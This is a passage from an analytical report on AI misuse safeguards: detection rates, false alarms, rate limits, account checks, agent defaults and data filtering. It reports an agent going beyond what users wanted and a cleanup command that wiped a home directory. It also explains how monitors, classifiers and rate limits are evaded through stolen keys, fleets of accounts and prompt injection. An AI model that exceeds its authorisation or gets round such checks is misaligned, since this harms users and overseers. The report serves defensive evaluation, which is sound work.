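All these reports count only the misuse that companies detected. If the number of banned accounts doubles, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved. A company that didn't monitor use would have no misuse to report. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and that the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may be why it found none, but it would also have found none if its monitoring had missed the misuse.

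Companies can estimate how many operations they miss. Suppose outside researchers uncover 20 operations without a company's help, and the company had already caught 12 of them. Its detection rate would be about 60% if those 20 were typical. They probably aren't, since outsiders mostly see propaganda and scams that have reached the public. Companies could also hire testers to misuse the service in agreed ways, then publish how many testers they caught and how quickly. Either exercise would be cheap, and funders would learn more from it than from another list of successes.

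### Whether monitoring deters anyone

Microsoft believes Storm-0558 limited its targets by weighing the information it wanted against the chance of detection. This is the best evidence for deterrence in the email case, but it is a guess about the hackers' motives. They may have wanted only certain mailboxes, and they tried to get back in by phishing almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key.

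People who misuse AI models seem to respond in much the same way. Those in Anthropic's report used VPNs (which disguise a user's location), foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts to hide. The hacktivist spread requests over several stolen keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. This takes some effort, so monitoring may deter less determined people. Anyone deterred would not appear in a threat report, so nobody knows how many there are. Employees misusing a company's own agent might be easier to deter, since they have jobs to lose.

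### False alarms

The main difficulty with automated monitoring is arithmetic. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 10 harmful sessions. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. In general,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

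where *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. With these figures the answer is 0.09%, or about one alert in 1,100.

Reviewing one day's alerts at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, so the company would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers to find nine harmful sessions. Catching all ten would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, because nearly all of them come from harmless use. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 harmless sessions.

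A second detector can do much of this reviewing. If a slower, more thorough detector examines only the flagged sessions and has the same error rates as the first, about 8 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which staff could review in nine hours. However, the system now misses two harmful sessions in ten instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both react to the same alarming words.

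Companies can also judge whole accounts instead of single sessions, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. If false alarms are independent, an honest user with 50 sessions has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of setting off five or more. Someone who runs scams all day will set off far more than five alarms. But a crime novelist or a security researcher may also set off alarms constantly, and an attacker who divides the work among stolen keys may stay below the threshold on each.

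This suggests that narrow rules improve safety more for the effort. Such rules can flag a previously unseen application reading the ambassador's mail, or a coding agent opening the payroll database. Both events are rare in normal use and easy to check, whereas a general detector for harmful intent has to handle everything people type. Even so, OpenAI missed some of its own alerts in the breach that involved Hugging Face, and more capable models may be even harder to monitor.

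### Storage and privacy

Storing text is cheap. If each of the million daily sessions takes up 50 kilobytes, six months of logs come to about 9 terabytes, which would cost $225 a month to store at an assumed $25 per terabyte per month. Agents that read long files could multiply this cost by a hundred, but it would still be small compared with reviewers' wages. At $40 an hour, 830 hours of review a day would cost about $33,000 daily.

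False alarms reduce privacy because they lead staff to read harmless conversations. In the example above, staff would read about 10,000 of these a day, some of them about illnesses or divorces. Storing summaries exposes less, but a summary may leave out the sentence that an investigator later needs. A reasonable compromise is to keep the account, time and tool calls for longer than the full text, and to let staff open the text only when there is an alert. The log should also mask passwords and keys. The criminals in Anthropic's report searched stolen databases for these, and a thief could also find them in an unmasked log of tool calls.

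### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for specified uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I).

*Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features must log when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act does not say what data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide. A developer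 could probably comply without some of the fields in the table above.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Data protection law can override this minimum. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a baseline for deciding how long to keep personal data.

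Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams think an organisational chart is enough to meet the oversight requirement. It says they need a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a way to escalate problems. The State Department had a similar arrangement in 2023, which made its log far more useful.

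None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A grant to a medical device maker for logs that the Act requires by August 2028 would mostly get them built a little sooner. An ordinary coding agent is not on the Act's high-risk list, so a grant to improve its logs could fund something the Act will not require.

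## Rate limits and account checks

Logs mostly help after someone has misused a system. A rate limit restricts how much anyone can do before staff look at the logs, and account checks make it harder for one person to pose as many users.

### How a rate limit works

A common way to limit request rates is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket of tokens, and every request uses one up. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full, and requests fail when it is empty. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* describes the limits on one of Amazon's cloud services, where the bucket for certain requests holds 50 tokens and gains 20 a second. A customer can send 50 requests at once but must then slow to 20 a second. If the customer stops instead, the bucket is full again after 2.5 seconds.

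Starting from a full bucket, the most requests an account can make in *t* seconds is

$$N(t) = B + rt$$

where *B* is the size of the bucket and *r* is the refill rate per second. That gives 1,250 requests in the first minute of continuous use and 1,200 in each minute after it. The method costs almost nothing to run, since the server only has to remember how many tokens each account had left and when it last checked.

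Anthropic uses the same method for programs that connect to Claude. (AI companies also limit "tokens" in another sense, the chunks of text that a model reads or writes.) According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an account on the lowest standard tier can send some models 1,000 requests a minute, and the highest standard limit is 13,000. Monthly spending caps run from $500 to $200,000.

A limit per minute protects the servers from a sudden surge of requests but hardly restrains a patient user, since 60 requests a minute comes to 86,400 a day. A daily limit of 1,000 requests would stop a program running at that speed after about 17 minutes, but it would also prevent a researcher from processing 1,500 documents in a day.

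A monthly spending cap can be tighter than a rate limit. If a request costs one cent, a $500 cap allows 50,000 requests, which an account sending 1,000 a minute would use up in 50 minutes. Customers can set a lower cap for themselves, which also limits what a thief can do with a stolen API key.

OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, so a homework app built on its models counts as one customer even if a million pupils use it. OpenAI advises such businesses to set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each user, and to cut off or review anyone who exceeds it. Anthropic gives some new accounts lower limits and raises them as the accounts build up a history, which makes a newly opened false account less useful.

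### Why the number of accounts matters

Suppose a model's safeguards nearly always stop a certain harmful request, but one try in a thousand gets through. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds, here 0.1%. The term (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that every try fails.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
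|---|---|
| 100 (one account with a limit of 100) | 9.5% |
| 500 (five such accounts) | 39% |
| 5,000 (fifty such accounts) | 99.3% |
| 10,000 (one account with no limit) | Over 99.9% |

Someone can get around a cap of 100 tries per account by opening 50 accounts, which allows 5,000 tries. If the cap resets every day, one account can also reach 5,000 tries in 50 days. The cap then gives the company 50 days to spot the pattern in its usage records, but this delay helps little if nobody checks them.

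The formula also allows a rough comparison between account checks and research. Account checks that limit the attacker to five accounts instead of fifty cut the chance of success from 99.3% to 39%. Research that made the safeguards ten times as reliable would have the same effect, even if the attacker kept all fifty accounts. Doing both would reduce the chance to about 5%. The checks may well be cheaper, but only the better safeguards help against someone who needs just one account.

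Real tries are rarely independent. A filter that blocks a request because of its subject will probably block the same request again. In the extreme case that one request in a thousand always works and the others never do, repeating a single request 10,000 times still gives only a 0.1% chance of success. But people learn from their failures, so *p* may rise, and the formula will then understate the risk. The company can also act between tries. If it closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the other ninety never happen. If it can tell that fifty accounts belong to one person, it can close them all.

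### The copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The aim was distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

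Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China. It says the firms went through resellers that ran networks of false accounts, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

If the exchanges were spread evenly, each account made about 700 in total. Under Anthropic's current limits, an account on the lowest standard tier could send that many requests to some models in less than a minute. A limit strict enough to prevent the copying would have shut out many ordinary customers.

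Coordination between accounts exposed the campaigns. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

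In response, Anthropic built detectors for copying and for groups of accounts acting together. It shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often used to set up false accounts. It gave no figures on whether copying had fallen.

This is one company's account of its competitors. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. It argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could spread to anyone if released openly. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not support it with tests of the copied models.

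### Checking who the user is

An identity check makes extra accounts harder to open, because it is harder to find fifty people willing to show a passport than to get fifty email addresses. At an assumed $2 a check, checking 100 million users would cost $200 million and take away their anonymity, while checking only 10,000 security professionals would cost $20,000.

Under tiered access, users have to prove more about themselves before they can use a system's more dangerous abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous access to basic systems for learning, registration for research tools, and vetting of organisations that want the most capable models. It also warns against using worries about the most advanced systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk.

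Companies have taken account checks furthest in cybersecurity, where a defender and a criminal may ask the same question, such as whether a software flaw really lets an intruder in. As with the phishing email that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the company cannot tell the purpose from the text, so it checks who is asking.

An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's April 2025 ID check covered organisations, not individual users. In February 2026 the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By May the programme was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's description in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026).

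OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program. In the table, "exploit" means code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploits, with specialised models |
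| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and have a hardware security key, which is a small physical device for signing in. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks individuals for photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. For Red Team Access, it wants proof of the applicant's security work and background checks on staff. It reviews every Specialized Access application with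 the US government.

An account can still be stolen after it passes a check. Anthropic therefore makes organisations in the programme replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even for Defense Access. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used one stolen key to attack victims for about three weeks would have needed a new key every week. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

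In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's checks with the know-your-customer rules for banks. Banks learn what is normal for a customer so that they can spot unusual activity, and they examine riskier customers more closely. Helton finds it unclear whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

There is little evidence of what the programmes achieve. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The Red tier therefore restricts a capability that other users do not get, and Blue approval makes little difference to the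 riskiest requests.

These figures measure how often a model complies, so they don't show whether the account checks keep out criminals. As evidence of the model's benefits, OpenAI quotes a customer, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who says it finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. This is encouraging, but it is a testimonial chosen by the company selling the model.

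The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI admitted a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts and told some users to apply again. OpenAI did not say in its notice how many accounts were involved or whether anyone had misused them. To show that vetting works, companies could publish how many applicants they reject, how many verified users they later ban, and how many hired testers get through with false papers.

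### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

Messaging apps provide better measurements of volume limits. In 2018, after false rumours on WhatsApp had helped to set off mob killings in India, the company limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was five in India and 20 elsewhere, and in January 2019 WhatsApp made it five worldwide. In April 2020 it added a stricter limit of one chat at a time for any message that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so this rule relies only on a count of forwards.

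Lowering a forwarding limit can greatly reduce a message's reach. If one person in every chat forwards a message to five more chats, four rounds of forwarding reach 780 chats, compared with four chats if each person forwards it to only one. Users could still forward the message again by hand, but many evidently did not bother. WhatsApp said its earlier limits had cut forwarding by 25% worldwide, and a few weeks after the 2020 rule it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages.

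This is good evidence that an easily implemented default can change what people do in a very large service. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because WhatsApp counted all messages alike, whether they were jokes, prayers or rumours about kidnappers. The figures do not show whether fewer people believed false rumours or whether anyone escaped violence. They also come from the company itself, without a comparison group, and the 2020 figure dates from the first months of the pandemic, when people's messaging habits were changing for other reasons.

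### Where limits and checks do little

Volume limits suit harms that grow with volume. A scammer who can send 100 messages a day instead of 10,000 reaches a hundredth as many people. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer, and no limit helps once they have it. For that person, the 9.5% in the first row of the table of tries is the chance of getting everything they need. Companies therefore need to keep *p* very low for such requests, which requires safeguards and the research behind them.

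Rate limits and account checks also do not apply to open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A person who runs one on their own computer has no account to verify and no cap on requests. Kapoor and Narayanan put these models only a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, checks on the best models mostly delay attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

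A restriction can fail to delay misuse at all. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. According to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he found no risks beyond those already posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the restriction reduced risk by almost nothing. Checks make more sense for new abilities, such as the critical hacking skills that led OpenAI to delay its Astra model in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

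The restrictions also burden honest heavy users. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews take longer. An organisation already under attack can't wait that long. OpenAI's programme is not open in every region, and individuals cannot apply for its Red tier.

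To get Red Team Access, a small testing company without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year. A company founded in July 2026 would have to wait until July 2027 unless it first earned public credit for finding a software flaw. That would be difficult for a company that wanted the model to help with that kind of work.

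## Default settings

Changing a default setting takes very little effort from the company or its users, unlike account checks, and it can affect millions of people who never open the settings page. The gain in safety depends on how many people keep the setting and how much harm it prevents.

### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people tend to stick with a default: changing it takes effort, they may take it as advice from whoever set it, and they may see it as what they already have and be reluctant to give it up. Inattention also keeps defaults in place, since people don't change settings they don't know about.

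Defaults in one study worked better when people took them as advice or as the status quo. A programmer whose new agent has full internet access by default may therefore assume that its makers consider this safe.

A bad default can hurt more than a good one helps. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default. A company that is unsure which setting suits its users could get much of the benefit of a good default by making them choose once, during installation.

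### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an option that people had to select with the same option preselected as the default. On average the default shifted behaviour by 0.68 standard deviations, and in yes-or-no decisions it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. But ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect.

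Journals prefer striking results, so published averages may be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, correcting for this bias cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. If half of people would pick an option anyway, an effect of 0.68 raises that share to about 81%, while an effect of 0.12 raises it to 56%.

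Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that such averages mix very different interventions, such as bigger cafeteria portions and changes to a form. It calculates that even Maier's model implies an average effect of 0.26 among the nudges that work in the intended direction. The objection is fair, so a funder should look for evidence on the particular default it is considering.

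*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the best-known comparison of published nudge studies with large field trials, found that nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, against 1.4 points in 126 trials by two US government teams. The later published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication. The main comparison covers reminders, simpler letters and similar nudges but leaves out changes to defaults, so it provides little evidence about them. DellaVigna and Linos do say that defaults tend to have larger effects, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues.

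Retirement saving gives better long-run evidence. In an early study, 86% of new employees joined a pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked employees' retirement savings at nine US firms. According to PLANSPONSOR, it compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the firms introduced automatic features with 55,937 hired in the year before.

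Choi and colleagues found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Earlier research had put the figure at 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. People changed jobs and withdrew their savings, and only 40% of those due for an automatic increase in contributions accepted the first one. A default can change a setting for most people and still have much less effect on the outcome. The same could happen with a safe default on an AI agent if its user switches agents every few months.

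### Two-step sign-in

The closest evidence from security concerns sign-ins that require proof of identity besides the password. Google began turning this requirement on automatically for users in 2021. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that the company had enrolled over 150 million people and that compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%.

That wording suggests a comparison with the same users before enrolment, but 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with people who were not enrolled. Attacks may have fallen for everyone over the period, which would distort the first comparison. The second may be distorted because Google began with accounts that were already suitably configured, according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022), and their owners may be more careful than average. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account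 breaches in half* reports that Google did not disclose how many accounts were compromised. Kim was Google's director of account security, and the post also promotes the company's products.

In October 2019, Microsoft turned on a package of "security defaults" for new business customers, including a second proof of identity. When the company had only offered the second proof as an option, fewer than 2% of monthly users took it up, according to Miller (2025). *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that by May 2022 the package covered more than 30 million organisations, and that most left it on. These organisations experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall.

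The comparison group of all customers included the protected organisations, so comparing them with only unprotected organisations would have shown a larger gap. But the protected organisations were mostly newer customers, and criminals may have attacked them at a different rate. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the result. Its *Journey to zero trust* gives sales partners a 79% version of the figure to use with reluctant customers, along with the claim that a second proof of identity can stop 99.9% of identity-related attacks.

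Weinert also reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts did not have this protection. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only 2% of all accounts had it, 98% of hacked accounts would lack it even if it did nothing. If that 2% made up 0.1% of hacked accounts, protected accounts were about 95% less likely to be hacked than the others. Some of that difference could be because their owners were more careful.

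Despite these problems, a large benefit is plausible, because a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. Microsoft has since made the second proof of identity mandatory for everyone who uses Azure, its cloud service.

### What AI agents ship with

A coding agent needs defaults for what it can change, whether it can reach the internet, and who approves risky actions. The two leading products set these defaults differently.

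| Product | Default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Edits files only in the active workspace, with network access off |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | An automated check reviews risky actions |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Connects only to listed websites |
| Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | The same kind of automated check, from late October 2026 |

The entry for Anthropic's cloud comes from Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide.

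In March 2026, Claude Code still requested approval by default for every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on the plans in the table. Business customers using Claude Code through an Enterprise plan or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

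Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the check. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project freely. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them:

1. A fast filter looks at the action and blocks anything doubtful.
2. If the filter objects, the classifier reasons through the case more carefully and may allow the action after all.
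3. If it still objects, the agent has to find a safer way to do the job.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might sway it toward a bad decision.

Many other agents are harder to assess. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* reports that 9 of the 30 agents in an MIT index had no documentation of guardrails against harmful actions.

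### How carefully people review requests

Users approved almost all of Claude Code's requests, so requiring approval before every action may be a less strict default than it looks. Anthropic earlier counted a 93% approval rate, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

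Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were shown. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding human approval to auto mode would have caught only 6 more, for a total of 943.

People do pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge than lines of code, so requiring approval for plans may be a better use of people's attention.

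Anthropic has an interest in these results, since agents that run for hours without interruption are a selling point. The testers also worked in a test environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. An outside funder could pay for the same experiment on several companies' agents, with programmers working on their own projects. It would cost much less than most research programmes, and the results could influence a setting that millions of people use.

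Auto mode also does worse on real cases than on planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

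### Defaults and the model underneath

A safer default adds less protection when the model already resists attack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. They succeeded against Anthropic's newest models 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, and never in auto mode.

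The automatic review reduced risk by about 13 percentage points for OpenAI's model, while auto mode reduced it by less than a tenth of a point for Anthropic's. Making the model more resistant did more than any permission setting in this test, which is a reason to spend on research. But companies that deploy someone else's model can't retrain it, and they can change the settings today.

The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review soon afterwards. The gap between the products may have changed.

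### Sandboxes and the reach of agent tools

A sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary, because a command that can only access one folder needs less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that cut permission requests by 84% in internal testing. Users might read the remaining requests more carefully, but even early in a session, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, so most of the benefit has to come from the sandbox itself.

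Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic warns that the agent's file tools and some outside connections still run directly on the user's computer. Users can put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, but any route to the internet could still leak data the agent can read. Anthropic has had to revise its own designs after failures along permitted network routes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Anthropic also calls sandboxes "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

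The maintenance problem grows as agents get more general tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein separates tools for constrained environments, such as one company's calendar, from tools for unconstrained ones, such as a web browser or a whole computer.

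Only 14.3% of the tools were unconstrained, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period. Of those downloads, 94% involved tools that can act as well as read. A company can set a sensible default for a tool that only sends calendar invitations, but a yes-or-no permission doesn't work well for a browser, which can fetch a necessary file or malware.

These figures describe what the tools can reach, and some users may have run them inside a sandbox. Download counts also don't measure how often people used a tool, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download data. Human experts and the AI model that sorted the packages agreed 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the result as half of downloaded agents, but Stein counted downloads of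 tools, and one agent may have dozens of them.

### Sharing, storage and age

Chatbots also have privacy defaults. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had pressed a share button, perhaps to send a conversation to a friend. xAI had not warned them that the button created a public web page that search engines could list. Excluding these pages from search results by default would have cost almost nothing.

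ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results even though OpenAI kept shared chats out of search by default. Users had to tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable, and some evidently did so without understanding what it meant. The safe default did not protect them because it was too easy to override. OpenAI removed the option to make chats discoverable.

Companies can also choose defaults that suit themselves. When Anthropic asked its consumer users in August 2025 whether it could train models on their chats, the switch was already set to yes. If they agreed, the company would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Given the evidence on defaults, the number who accepted would be a poor measure of how many wanted their chats used this way.

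To protect minors, a company has to decide how to treat users whose age it doesn't know. OpenAI said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would default to its under-18 version for these users. This protects teenagers who lie about their age, but if the system mistakenly applied the under-18 version to 2% of 100 million adults, two million people would face restrictions or an identity check.

### When an agent has too much access

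Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* describes a user who asked Claude Code to organise packages in an old repository and approved the cleanup command it suggested. The command wiped the user's home directory, including documents, downloads and stored passwords. This is an anecdote on a company blog, but it fits the evidence on approvals. The agent could delete anything its user could, and the only safeguard was the user's review of the command. A sandbox limited to the repository would have protected the user's other files.

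Professional testers make mistakes with settings too. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular had let its agents connect to the internet, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Anthropic had disclosed a similar misconfiguration a week earlier. If a test environment has no network connection by default, a forgotten step usually leads to a failed test instead of an agent on the open internet.

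### Whether strict defaults last

The main objection to strict defaults is that people switch them off. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most of Microsoft's customers kept their security defaults, but those interrupt people only occasionally, for a second proof of identity, whereas an agent may interrupt them hundreds of times a day.

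A rough way to compare defaults is to multiply the share of sessions in which people keep the setting by the share of dangerous actions it stops. If people keep approval requests on in 75% of sessions and catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the default stops about 10% overall. An automated check that catches 89% would stop about 67% if people kept it on equally often, and it would stop more than approval requests as long as people kept it on in more than about 11% of sessions. A sandbox that stops 95% of dangerous actions would stop less than 50% overall if half its users found it annoying and switched it off.

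This is an average, and the change may leave careful users worse off. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

There is less evidence on whether strict defaults drive people to looser products. Google and Microsoft could interrupt their users without losing many because changing email provider is a nuisance, whereas a programmer can install a rival coding agent in minutes. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Keen users may have adopted it first, but if auto mode caused even part of the gain, a company that insisted on manual approval would be at a disadvantage.

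Companies will often pay for defaults that are both safer and more convenient. They have much less reason to pay for defaults that make the product slower or require giving up data they want to keep. Outside funders could do more there by paying people to test products and publish which ones ship with unsafe settings.

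## Cleaning training data

Cleaning the training data changes what a model learns, so unlike logs, rate limits and default settings, it also works on models that people download and run themselves. Some of this practice has been routine for decades, but the methods that matter most for severe risks come from very recent research.

### The steps

A developer usually starts by removing duplicates. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one copy of any that match. To find near-copies, such as a press release printed on forty news sites under different headlines, it compares documents more loosely by the phrases they share. Removing copies saves computing time and leaves less text for the steps that need more computation. It also helps privacy, because a model is more likely to repeat a passage word for word if it has trained on it many times.

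The next step is to remove secrets and personal data. Pattern-matching finds many API keys and card numbers with little effort because they follow fixed formats. It will miss personal data that has no fixed format, such as a forum post about a named neighbour's illness.

A program removes test questions from training data by looking for long runs of words that also appear in the tests. It can miss questions that have been translated or reworded.

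Synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model wrote, needs the same checks for errors and harmful content as any other text. The developer should also record which model wrote it, because a model trained on the text can pick up the first model's tendencies even when the text looks harmless.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge is harder than the kinds of cleaning described above. A document about how viruses spread may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and a developer may have hundreds of millions of documents to sort.

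### A two-stage filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology to make a blocklist.
2. A program searched all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two passed without further review, which covered 91.58% of the main dataset.
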